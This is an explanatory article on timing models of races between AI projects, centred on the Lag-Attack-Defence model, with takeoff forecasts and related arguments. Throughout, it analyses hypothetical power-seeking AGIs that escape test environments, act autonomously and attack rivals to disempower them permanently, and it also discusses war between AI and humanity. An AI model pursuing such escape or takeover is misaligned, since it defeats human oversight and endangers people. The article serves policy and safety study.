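# Modelling races between AI projects with time parameters

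## What a timing model of an AI race represents

An AI race is a competition in which developers each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before the others do. A timing model describes the race in durations: how far the second developer trails the first, how long an AI system takes to become able to act on its own, and how long an attack or a defence takes to prepare. One can then work out whether the leader can do something irreversible before anyone can stop it. The most explicit model of this kind is the Lag-Attack-Defence (LAD) model, which the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein set out in a draft for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety.

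The contestants are usually AI projects. A project is an effort to build advanced AI under a single controller, and it may be a company, a government programme or, if the last steps turn out to be easy, a small team. Single control matters because, as Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, an AI system whose many copies worked for different owners could outproduce all of humanity without giving anyone an advantage over rivals. Grace's text is a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is the source of much of the vocabulary.

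### Takeoff, and what a lead could buy

Most technological leads do not let the leader shut out everyone else, but some authors expect AI to be different because a good enough AI system could do the intellectual work of AI research. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the preceding chapter, lays out Bostrom's version, in which a system improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People supply the effort at first. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply most of the effort itself, and each later improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Progress then accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

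Bostrom calls the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a "takeoff". A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one.

The feedback can also be very weak. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google made finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast as the last. To reach crossover, a project's own output would have to make up most of what the project needs, which *Superintelligence 6* describes as fairly hard to imagine even for Google.

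Models that write research code are a better candidate than a search engine. In a 2026 review of the evidence, IFP, a US think tank, reported that the length of the software tasks AI models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated that AI research would be fully automated by 2028. It was less clear whether existing partial automation was speeding up progress overall. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models were on a new, higher trend, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its own data as of August.

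If a takeoff widened one project's lead enough, that project would gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes the definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If the project uses this advantage, the outcome is unipolar, with one AI system dominant. In a multipolar outcome, several systems survive with comparable power.

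People disagree about how easily a lead turns into such an advantage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's guide, argues that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which is conceivable but unlikely. The estimate depends heavily on the budget, and by the same arithmetic a project that spends a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump.

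*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a different step. Very advanced AI might well dominate rivals who have only today's systems but fail to dominate a rival whose AI is slightly behind. Such close rivals are plausible because, with present security, a well-resourced state can steal a model instead of building its own.

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds that a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb exploded in July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. In the meantime, a rival needs only enough strength to resist, which Wu thinks usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate. A single example from the 1940s is weak evidence that this is usually true, but the claim suits a timing model because it compares two durations.

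The underlying question, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the polarity problem, is how probable a unipolar outcome is, given that at least one artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI ordinarily means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, but they use it more narrowly, for a general system that also plans strategically, seeks power, and will improve itself if it can. Their estimates are conditional on such a system existing, so someone who thinks that nobody will build one, or that its makers will reliably detect it and switch it off, can accept the model and still not worry much.

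Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein care about polarity because they think multipolar outcomes are safer for people. Suppose one AGI in ten turns out to share humanity's values. A single winner would have a one-in-ten chance of being friendly, but a large surviving population would include about ten percent friendly systems, and humanity could hope for a place in some coalition. The argument works if each system's values are independent of the others'. If competing companies train their systems in similar ways, the systems may all go wrong together, and a large population could contain no friendly member at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves raise another worry, that several superintelligences might fight long wars with humanity as a bystander, and they call their preference tentative. The model does not depend on that preference, so a reader who would rather have one winner can do the same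 calculation and reverse the recommendations.

### From one comparison to four durations

Bostrom compares the lag between projects with the speed of takeoff. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, the leading project in past technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI leads are similar, a takeoff lasting days would usually end before the second project's began, while a takeoff lasting decades would involve several projects at once. The comparison is less conclusive for takeoffs of intermediate length. Grace notes that if takeoff accelerates, a project that started just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

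Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from nearly the same idea. If the first AGI gathers power quickly compared with the delay before the second one arises, it would probably keep the second one down. They call this a natural first thought but find it too vague to calculate with. It leaves open how many quantities matter and how someone who is unsure about each of them should arrive at a probability.

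In the informal version, "quickly" covers two separate processes, becoming able to act and preparing a particular attack, and a system could be fast at the first and slow at the second. The informal version also leaves out the time the follower needs to defend itself, and includes only whether it arrives in time. A follower that already exists may still need weeks to make itself safe, and one that arrives late may survive because its defence is quick.

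A more ordinary rivalry has the same parts. Two bakers rent shops in a town with one flour mill. Each needs three months to fit out the shop, and the second baker gets the keys two months after the first. Once open, the first baker needs six weeks to negotiate an exclusive contract with the mill, which would close the other bakery for good. The second baker can block this by getting a supply guarantee from the mill, which takes two weeks to negotiate and can't be discussed until the second shop is open. The first baker therefore gets the exclusive contract four and a half months after getting the keys, a month before the second baker could have secured the guarantee. If the second baker had been only two weeks behind, the guarantee would have come four months after the first baker got the keys, and both shops would have survived.

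In the LAD model, takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This endpoint differs from Bostrom's, since an AGI may reach it well before it is superintelligent. Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's. Attack time (AT) is how long an attack takes, where an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival who has mounted no defence. Defence time (DT) is how long it takes to mount a defence. In the basic model, the follower cannot begin its defence until its own takeoff has ended.

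Many models of conflict have no time parameters. They compare the strength of the two sides at a single moment and convert the comparison into a probability of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does this for two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. The leader's probability of victory depends on its relative advantage in capability, and uncertainty about the technology reduces the effect of that advantage. If that uncertainty falls to zero, even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model uses a head start instead of a capability gap. Computing power, material resources and intelligence matter only through their effect on the durations. An AGI without internet access, for example, would need longer both to attack and to defend.

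### Companies, states and AI systems

The contestants may be companies, states, or AI systems acting for themselves. Modellers use the same quantities for all three, so it is easy to reuse a number from one contest in another where it means something else.

When companies race, part of any lead is hidden. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible to its rival, and start to earn money, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm get further ahead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly. The firm usually wins less than an LAD attack would bring, because losing customers does not permanently disempower a competitor. The winner's position is also insecure, because a government that expects an intelligence explosion may want to take over the leading project, as Bostrom discusses.

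For states, the danger is a secret advance by a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a pause between two leading AI powers and defines the response window as the time a country has to act on such an advance by the other. An agreement to pause holds only while each country's window is long enough. States also have options that the LAD model leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that governments will consider sabotage and military strikes if a rival's AI threatens to subjugate them. Neither requires an AGI, so a follower that has not begun its takeoff might still stop the leader.

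Lead times became a policy question in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. IFP recommends extending the US lead to gain time for managing the risks, since a longer lead lets its holder slow down for longer before a rival catches up.

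Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their model for AI systems that act for themselves. They think the first AGI has reason to disable anything that could later obstruct its plans, and the second, knowing this, has reason to prepare a defence. The lag in their model is the time between one AGI coming into existence and the next. The gap between two companies' product launches is at best a rough indication of this lag, because a company may keep a system in-house for months and capability may grow in unpredictable jumps that one project makes long before another.

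The paper does not recommend the model for a conflict between AGIs and humanity, because takeoff time and lag time have no natural meaning for humans. The model also takes its idea of attack and defence from cybersecurity, where a successful attack might destroy an AGI completely and a successful defence might hold against every later attempt. According to the paper, disempowering humanity would probably look much more like a conventional war.

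## Write the race as a comparison of durations

In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, each AGI prepares as soon as it can, the first to attack and the second to defend. Both survive if the defence is complete when the attack comes; otherwise, only one does.

*The Polarity Problem* is a draft from May 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). It belongs to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection the fellows released to get feedback. The arithmetic is short and anyone can check it, so the draft status matters more for the assumptions, several of which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave for later work.

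### What counts as an attack or a defence

An attack must be able to disempower its target permanently. Stealing a copy of a rival's software or knocking its data centre offline for a month does not count, because the rival can recover. Attack time is how long the leader needs to disempower its rival permanently, which may be much longer than it needs to cause harm. Any means would qualify if the effect were permanent, including corrupting the rival's software, destroying its hardware or persuading its owners to delete it.

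A defence is whatever makes such an attack fail. It also protects an AGI fully once finished and not at all before then, so an AGI that is a day short of finishing is as exposed as one that never started. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model to many AGIs, they assume that one completed defence works against attacks from every source.

Both durations start when takeoff ends. Even a very capable AGI has not finished its takeoff until it is "released", or acting autonomously. Its designers might release it on purpose or by accident, or it might escape on its own. Suppose a system becomes capable of planning an attack in March but stays inside a company's test environment until June. Its takeoff ends in June, so an estimate of its attack time should count from then.

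### Two finishing times

Start a clock when the leader comes into existence. The leader finishes its takeoff at time TT and then needs AT for its attack, so the earliest possible attack comes at TT + AT. The follower comes into existence at time LT, finishes its takeoff at LT + TT, and completes its defence at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar exactly when the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

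Takeoff time appears on both sides, so one can subtract it:

AT < LT + DT

The result is easier to see if the clock starts at the end of the leader's takeoff. The follower then needs LT to reach the same stage and another DT to defend itself, so the leader has LT + DT to complete an attack. A longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally, so it doesn't change this period. If the two takeoffs have different lengths, the comparison must include the difference.

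It is also useful to calculate the margin, LT + DT − AT. A positive margin is how late the defence comes, and a negative one is how much time the follower has to spare. Each extra day of lag or defence time, or each day less of attack time, adds one day to the margin. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly subtracts the delay before a country's response takes effect from the time its rival needs to catch up.

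If attack and defence each take ten days to prepare and the follower is one day behind, the leader can attack ten days after its takeoff ends. The follower's defence would be ready on the eleventh day, one day too late. To survive, the follower has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, and the difference has to be greater than the lag.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this as a bias towards offence, though the phrase can mislead. People who say that attack is easier than defence often mean either that a given investment achieves more in attack than in defence, or that moving first is an advantage. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) separates these two claims. The bias in the LAD model is a first-mover advantage, since it comes entirely from the lag and would exist even if attacking and defending were equally easy. If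 the follower attacked the leader instead, the same lag would help the defender.

### Two races in days

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two sets of average durations in an example about uncertainty. The table uses these averages as exact numbers of days and adds an arbitrary takeoff time of 20 days so that the events can be dated.

| | First race | Second race |
|---|---|---|
| Lag time (LT) | 60 days | 15 days |
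| Attack time (AT) | 6 days | 30 days |
| Defence time (DT) | 3 days | 3 days |
| Leader finishes takeoff | day 20 | day 20 |
| Leader's attack is ready | day 26 | day 50 |
| Follower comes into existence | day 60 | day 15 |
| Follower finishes takeoff | day 80 | day 35 |
| Follower's defence is ready | day 83 | day 38 |
| Outcome | unipolar | multipolar |

In the first race the leader wins by 57 days, although a defence takes only half as long as an attack. Even an instant defence would not save the follower, because the attack comes 54 days before the follower finishes its takeoff. To survive, the follower would have to be less than 3 days behind the leader, or the attack would have to take more than 63 days.

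The follower in the second race survives with 12 days to spare. If it were 28 days behind instead of 15, its defence would be ready on day 51, one day too late. The leader would also win if it cut its attack time from 30 days to 17. So an error of two weeks in any one estimate could reverse the outcome of the second race, but would not change the outcome of the first.

The dates also make clear something that can't be seen from the inequality, which is that the leader in the first race attacks on day 26, before the follower exists. At that point the leader has to disempower a project, with human staff and perhaps a government behind it, that would otherwise produce an AGI on day 60. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe the leader as attacking all "potentially superintelligent actors", which could include such a project. But stopping a company from building an AGI is a different task from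 disabling an AGI, and there is no reason to expect the two to take equally long.

The situation arises whenever the lag exceeds TT + AT. If takeoff lasted more than 54 days in the first race, the follower would already exist on the day of the attack. Takeoff time can therefore affect what the leader must attack, and perhaps how long the attack takes, even though it does not appear in the final comparison.

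### When one comparison is enough

Sometimes you can predict the outcome without adding the durations together. If defence takes longer than attack (DT > AT), the leader wins whatever the lag, because its attack would be ready first even if both AGIs began takeoff at the same moment, which is the best case for the follower. If the lag is longer than the attack (LT > AT), the leader also wins, because it strikes before the follower has finished its takeoff and begun its defence. The first race meets the second condition, with a lag of 60 days and an attack time of 6 days.

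These shortcuts are useful because people can often judge which of two durations is longer without a good estimate of either. Someone who thinks that rival projects will be months apart, and that an AGI could prepare an attack in days, can conclude without knowing anything about defence that the leader would win.

Each condition guarantees a unipolar outcome, but neither is necessary for one, so the follower can still lose when both fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a case, without units, in which AT is 100, DT is 50 and LT is 51. Both conditions fail, because defence takes half as long as attack and the lag is only about half the attack time. But LT + DT is 101, one more than AT, so the leader wins.

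Three unequal durations can be ordered in six ways. In four of these orders the attack time is not the longest, and the leader wins. In the other two the attack time is the longest, and the order alone does not determine the outcome. For example, the case above and the second race both have attack longest and defence shortest, but the leader wins only one of them. Adding up the probabilities of the four winning orders therefore gives only a minimum for the probability of a unipolar outcome.

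### What the simple model assumes

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions and make a ninth by giving both AGIs the same takeoff, attack and defence times. Each assumption rules out something that could happen in a real contest.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Automatic behaviour: the leader attacks and the follower defends as soon as each can | An AGI that holds back because a failed attack would cost too much, or that has more urgent things to do |
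| Fixed roles: only the leader may attack and only the follower may defend | A follower that strikes at the leader, or a leader that secures itself first |
| Known positions: both AGIs know which of them began takeoff first | An AGI that hesitates because an unseen rival may be ahead of it |
| Two agents | A leader that must defeat several rivals, each with its own lag and defence |
| Equal times for both sides | An AGI that takes longer than its rival to do the same thing |
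| Certain outcomes: an attack works if and only if the target has no completed defence | A lucky attack, a leaky defence, or damage that falls short of total defeat |
| No bargaining | A settlement in which the weaker side makes concessions and survives |
| No knowledge of the other's choice | A follower that sees an attack coming and changes its plans |
| One encounter | A second attack after the first one fails |

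Later versions of the model in the same draft drop the first four assumptions. The assumption of equal times is mostly a convenience. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an AGI aligned with human values might be slightly less capable than an unaligned one because of the extra constraints on it. Giving each AGI its own durations could account for this, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge that for most purposes it isn't worth making the user estimate more numbers.

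In the simple version, both AGIs would act the same way whatever they knew, so assuming that neither knows the other's choice has no effect. The assumption matters once they can choose. For example, a leader that expects the follower to notice an attack has to consider how likely the follower is to defend itself if attacked, which may be higher than the overall likelihood that it defends.

The assumption that the durations fully determine the outcome is a more serious restriction. It means that a leader that is ahead by one day wins as surely as one that is ahead by 57 days. It does not require anyone to know the durations.

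Economists who study conflict use a contest success function, which gives the expected success of an attack from the two sides' efforts. The LAD model has a simple one, which takes three durations and gives 1 if AT is less than LT + DT and 0 otherwise. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that all-or-nothing success is often a useful simplification but think it is wrong in many cases, such as a cyberattack on another country's infrastructure, where it is more natural to speak of degrees of success and of uncertainty. This is a problem for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who base their account of attack and defence on cybersecurity.

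They sketch a possible repair, in which the leader's chance of success depends on how much each side can bring to the conflict at the moment of the attack. If the leader spends computing power C1 and the follower spends C2, one candidate for the leader's chance is

C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

where m sets how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice the follower's computing power would win two times in three if m is 1, and about 94% of the time if m is 4. At very high values of m even a small advantage makes victory nearly certain, which is close to the all-or-nothing rule of the simple model. The price of the repair is that one must know how capability grows during and after takeoff, and the simple model avoids that question entirely.

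Excluding bargaining needs an argument, because fighting is wasteful. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that under very broad conditions both sides would prefer some settlement to a costly and risky fight. He found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one: either they have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly promise to keep the agreement.

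Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would arise between AGIs. Suppose the follower gives up some of its computing power in return for being left alone. The leader is now stronger and still gains by attacking, so the follower has no reason to make the concession. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that the leader might keep an agreement if it had enough to gain from trade, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

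The argument depends heavily on AGIs being no better than states at making binding agreements. If two AGIs could make an agreement that neither could break, the follower in the first race could survive by making concessions. These would have to be large, because without an agreement it is certain to lose. The follower in the second race would have little reason to concede anything. The durations would still affect the terms of the agreement, but they would not decide who survived.

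Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption of a single encounter by arguing that the first clash probably settles the matter, since either one AGI disables the other or it doesn't. That is reasonable if a completed defence is permanent. But if the leader can keep looking for new methods of attack, the follower in the second race is safe on day 50 but may not be on day 80, after the leader has had another 30 days to prepare. Defence would then be a continuing effort, which a single defence time would not describe well.

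They expect their main policy recommendations to hold if the remaining assumptions are relaxed, but they have not worked out most of these cases. The assumptions also err in different directions. Bargaining would tend to help the follower survive, while repeated attacks would tend to help the leader, so it is hard to say whether the simple model overstates or understates the chance of a unipolar outcome.

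### Why humanity does not fit as the follower

An attack on humanity would meet the definition, since the target can be any actor, but comparing durations would give a misleading result. Humanity can already plan and act, so its takeoff would have to be treated as having ended long ago, which would give it an enormous negative lag. The inequality would then imply that humanity had finished its defence before the AGI existed, and that no attack on it could ever succeed. This conclusion would follow only from humanity's age, regardless of its actual defences.

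Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses Fearon's bargaining approach instead. AI systems and people compete for a fixed stock of resources. In a war, each side has some chance of taking everything but suffers losses from fighting, while a settlement guarantees each side a share. They fight if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

Time still matters in this account, through changes in relative power. An AI system that is rapidly becoming stronger will be able to demand better terms next year, so people have reason to doubt any agreement it makes today. Goldstein limits the analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Goldstein thinks a strategic model of conflict with a vastly stronger system would be of little interest, because that system would lose almost nothing by fighting.

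## Choose a takeoff time and check whether it matters

Takeoff time cancels out of the simple LAD model, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that it has no effect on whether one AGI or several survive. But takeoff time cancels only if both takeoffs last equally long. Choosing a takeoff time also requires defining when takeoff starts and ends, and people who write about takeoff define these points very differently.

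### Where takeoff begins and ends

Bostrom's takeoff runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the LAD model's ends as soon as an AGI can attack or defend on its own. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of milestones instead. The first is an Automated Coder (AC), which can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also do all the research. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are of the median professional.

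Even this group has changed its starting point. Its earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, began with a "superhuman coder", which does the job of the best human coder faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. An AC is a somewhat lower bar, so the same events count as a longer takeoff under the newer definition.

The choice of endpoints can easily affect the estimate more than anything else. Suppose a company has an AC in January and a SAR in July. In September it trains a system that plans strategically and seeks power, and it keeps that system in a test environment until October. TED-AI follows the next January and ASI that June. Takeoff then lasts 17 months from AC to ASI, 12 months from AC to TED-AI, and one month in the LAD sense.

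In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same confusion in discussions of AI timelines. People may mean the time until AI reaches some capability, until it changes the physical world, until humans can no longer alter the outcome, or until everyone is dead.

### How long forecasters expect takeoff to last

Members of the AI Futures Project make separate forecasts. The table starts with the odds that one member, Eli Lifland, gave in December 2025. The October figures are the range of the project's forecasts that the economist Li Gan (2026) reports in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The newest figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), published on 10 November.

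| Date of forecast | From | To | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | ASI | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
| October 2026 | AC | TED-AI | medians of 9 to 18 months, 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years |
| November 2026 | the present | SAR | likely at some point in 2027 |
| November 2026 | the present | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The October medians differ by a factor of two, but the 90th percentiles show much more uncertainty. At least one set of forecasts leaves a 10% chance that the step from AC to TED-AI takes more than 15 years. In the project's simulations, some takeoffs go from SAR to ASI within months, while others stall until more computing power is available. The fast ones usually need a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Whether this happens depends largely on whether AI systems' skill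 at choosing experiments improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

Much of this is judgement. The model alone gave a 43% chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years, and Lifland raised it to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made very fast takeoffs less likely by counting the time a project needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also gave each simulated takeoff a one-in-four chance of having a six-month minimum length, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks.

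The main evidence behind the November forecast is a report by METR, a research group that sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

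Their new forecasts are dates rather than durations, but they still imply a limit on a duration. Less than 14 months remained until 2028, and no SAR existed yet. TED-AI can therefore arrive before 2028 only if the step from SAR to TED-AI takes less than 14 months, so the forecasters must think such a short step is at least 35–65% likely.

These numbers warrant caution. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The group's 2026 forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

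None of these forecasts gives the LAD model's takeoff time. If a strategic, power-seeking system acts autonomously from the day it is trained, that time is close to zero, even if going from AC to TED-AI takes 18 months. Entering 18 months for both AGIs would not distort the results in the simple model, but it could distort them a lot once the two takeoffs differ.

### When one takeoff is slower

Let TT_L be the leader's takeoff time and TT_F the follower's. The leader's attack is ready at TT_L + AT and the follower's defence at LT + TT_F + DT, so the leader wins when

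AT < LT + DT + (TT_F − TT_L)

Only the difference in length between the two takeoffs matters. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the follower survives with 12 days to spare when both takeoffs are equally long. It loses if its takeoff is more than 12 days longer than the leader's. For example, if the leader's takeoff lasts 20 days and the follower's lasts 33, the attack is ready on day 50 and the defence on day 51.

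A simple fix is to measure the lag between the ends of the two takeoffs. In the example it is 28 days instead of 15, and the original comparison works again with that number. This is also the lag to use if the follower catches up completely. If the follower needed only four days for its takeoff, it would finish on day 19, a day before the leader, and be the first able to attack.

A difference of 12 days is not large. Testing before release counts as part of takeoff, so a company that tests its system for two extra weeks adds two weeks to its takeoff time. If only the follower's developer does this, its AGI loses the race in the example. If only the leader's developer does it, the follower gets two more weeks to prepare. If both do it, the outcome doesn't change.

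The length of takeoff also matters if the follower is slower by some percentage. Suppose the follower always takes 10% longer than the leader. With a 20-day takeoff this adds two days, and the follower survives. With any takeoff longer than 120 days it adds more than 12 days, and the leader wins. Assuming an equal delay of a few days may be reasonable for short takeoffs, but for takeoffs of a year or more, two projects seem unlikely to finish within 12 days of each other just because they started 15 days apart.

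### Bostrom's six-month lead

The shape of the takeoff could also matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example in which Bostrom assumes that every project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, where AI takes over most of the work, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leading project starts six months ahead.

The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. By then the follower has spent six months in takeoff and is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader has a decisive strategic advantage. Steady progress would have taken the follower halfway to strong superintelligence, but takeoff is slow at first and then speeds up, so the follower is much further behind.

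Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff doesn't change the attack time, the defence time or the lag, which is six months throughout. Success is all or nothing in their simple model, so it doesn't matter how much more capable the attacker is. They accept that this reply fails if the chance of success depends on relative capability, and they leave open which assumption is better.

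Adding attack and defence times to Bostrom's example shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose both systems can act as soon as they reach human level, an attack takes eight months, and a defence takes one. The follower completes its defence in month 7 and the attack comes in month 8, so both survive. In the LAD model the follower is still safe in month 12, when its rival is a strong superintelligence, but Bostrom is right only if that rival can defeat a defence built by a human-level system.

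Here Bostrom's assumption seems more plausible, at least for software. A much more capable attacker would probably find weaknesses that the defender missed. A defence that relies on physical isolation or the threat of retaliation might last longer.

The reply has a second weakness, even if success is all or nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves say that very advanced AGIs would need less time to attack and to defend. In month 12, only the leader is very advanced, so its attack time should be shorter than at the start, while the follower still works at the pace of a much weaker system. The shape of takeoff can therefore change the outcome through AT and DT, unless we assume that both sides are equally quick.

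### Does a lead survive a slow takeoff?

In Bostrom's account, the leading project improves mainly through its own efforts. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could also dominate in a slower takeoff, even though many projects would contribute and one might expect none to get far ahead.

For most of human history, a technological lead of 30 years was probably too small to let one power dominate the world, but it was probably enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, when technology changed faster. Kokotajlo inferred that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If a soft takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and a project might keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

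Nobody came to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo attributed this to spying and leaks. Rivals then had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas in a soft takeoff they would have at most a few years to steal them from a single company.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused two measures of a lead. The first is the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. The second is the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to get to where the leader is now. When everyone's progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of ideas takes less time to close.

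Suppose the leader is 12 ideas ahead and everyone gains one idea a month. The follower needs a year to reach the leader's present position. If public research speeds up so that everyone gains ten ideas a month, the same 12-idea lead takes the follower only 1.2 months to cover. To keep a one-year lead, the leader would have to be 120 ideas ahead.

The result is different if all projects keep their ideas secret. Kokotajlo compares such projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

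Bostrom's widening gap and Kokotajlo's shrinking lead are therefore compatible. If A(t) is the leader's capability at time t, a follower that repeats the same path L months later has capability A(t − L). As long as progress accelerates, the difference A(t) − A(t − L) grows even though L stays constant, as in Bostrom's example, where the follower is always six months behind. Kokotajlo's retraction adds a source of progress that both projects share, which shortens L.

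In the LAD model, a shrinking lead means that the follower has the shorter takeoff. The follower starts later, when public research is moving faster, so the gap between the two projects is smaller when they finish than when they start. In the race with a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, the leader still wins by 3 days if a long takeoff reduces the lag to 6 days by the time both have finished. If it reduces the lag to 2 days, the follower survives by 1 day.

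The likelihood of such a reduction depends on how much of the progress the leader itself produces. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concludes that a lead is hard to keep if the leading project produces only a small share of the general progress. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff could probably gain a decisive advantage.

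A commenter asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and agreed that a better model could probably use ideas. If dominance does depend on the lead in ideas, the case for the retraction is much weaker, because that lead does not shrink. Another commenter suggested that leaks and spying might speed up less than AI research. Kokotajlo expected this to help the leader but was unsure whether it would be enough.

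### Takeoff time as a choice

So far takeoff time has been something to forecast. Gan treats it as the result of decisions by competing labs, each of which chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The takeoff in this model runs from AC to TED-AI, and an index F measures capability, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With x for the research share and K for the lab's total computing power, capability grows at the rate

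dF/dt = φ(F) · √(xK)

where φ(F) is the productivity of research. It rises tenfold over the takeoff because better models help with research. The square root means that four times as much computing power only doubles the pace.

To find the arrival date, divide both sides by φ(F) and add up the whole takeoff. The left side is then the total amount of research that the takeoff requires, which is the same for every lab. On the right, computing power doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, and the sum over T months is proportional to √x · (2^(T/12) − 1). This product must therefore be equal for all research shares. Gan assumes that a lab with a 50% share needs 18 months, which gives

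√x · (2^(T/12) − 1) = √0.5 · (2^(18/12) − 1)

If the lab halves its research share to 25%, 2^(T/12) rises from 2.83 to 3.59 and the takeoff takes 22.1 months, about four months longer. The delay is small because research has diminishing returns and a slower lab reaches the later stages with more computing power than a faster lab had.

Labs in the model have three reasons to hurry. They prefer earlier profits, each of the three labs counts only a third of the catastrophic risk that its speed adds, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The labs therefore put 50% of their resources into research and finish in 18 months. If a common rule set the same share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, they would put 0.06% into research and take 69 months. The probability of a catastrophe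 during takeoff would fall from 75% to 6%.

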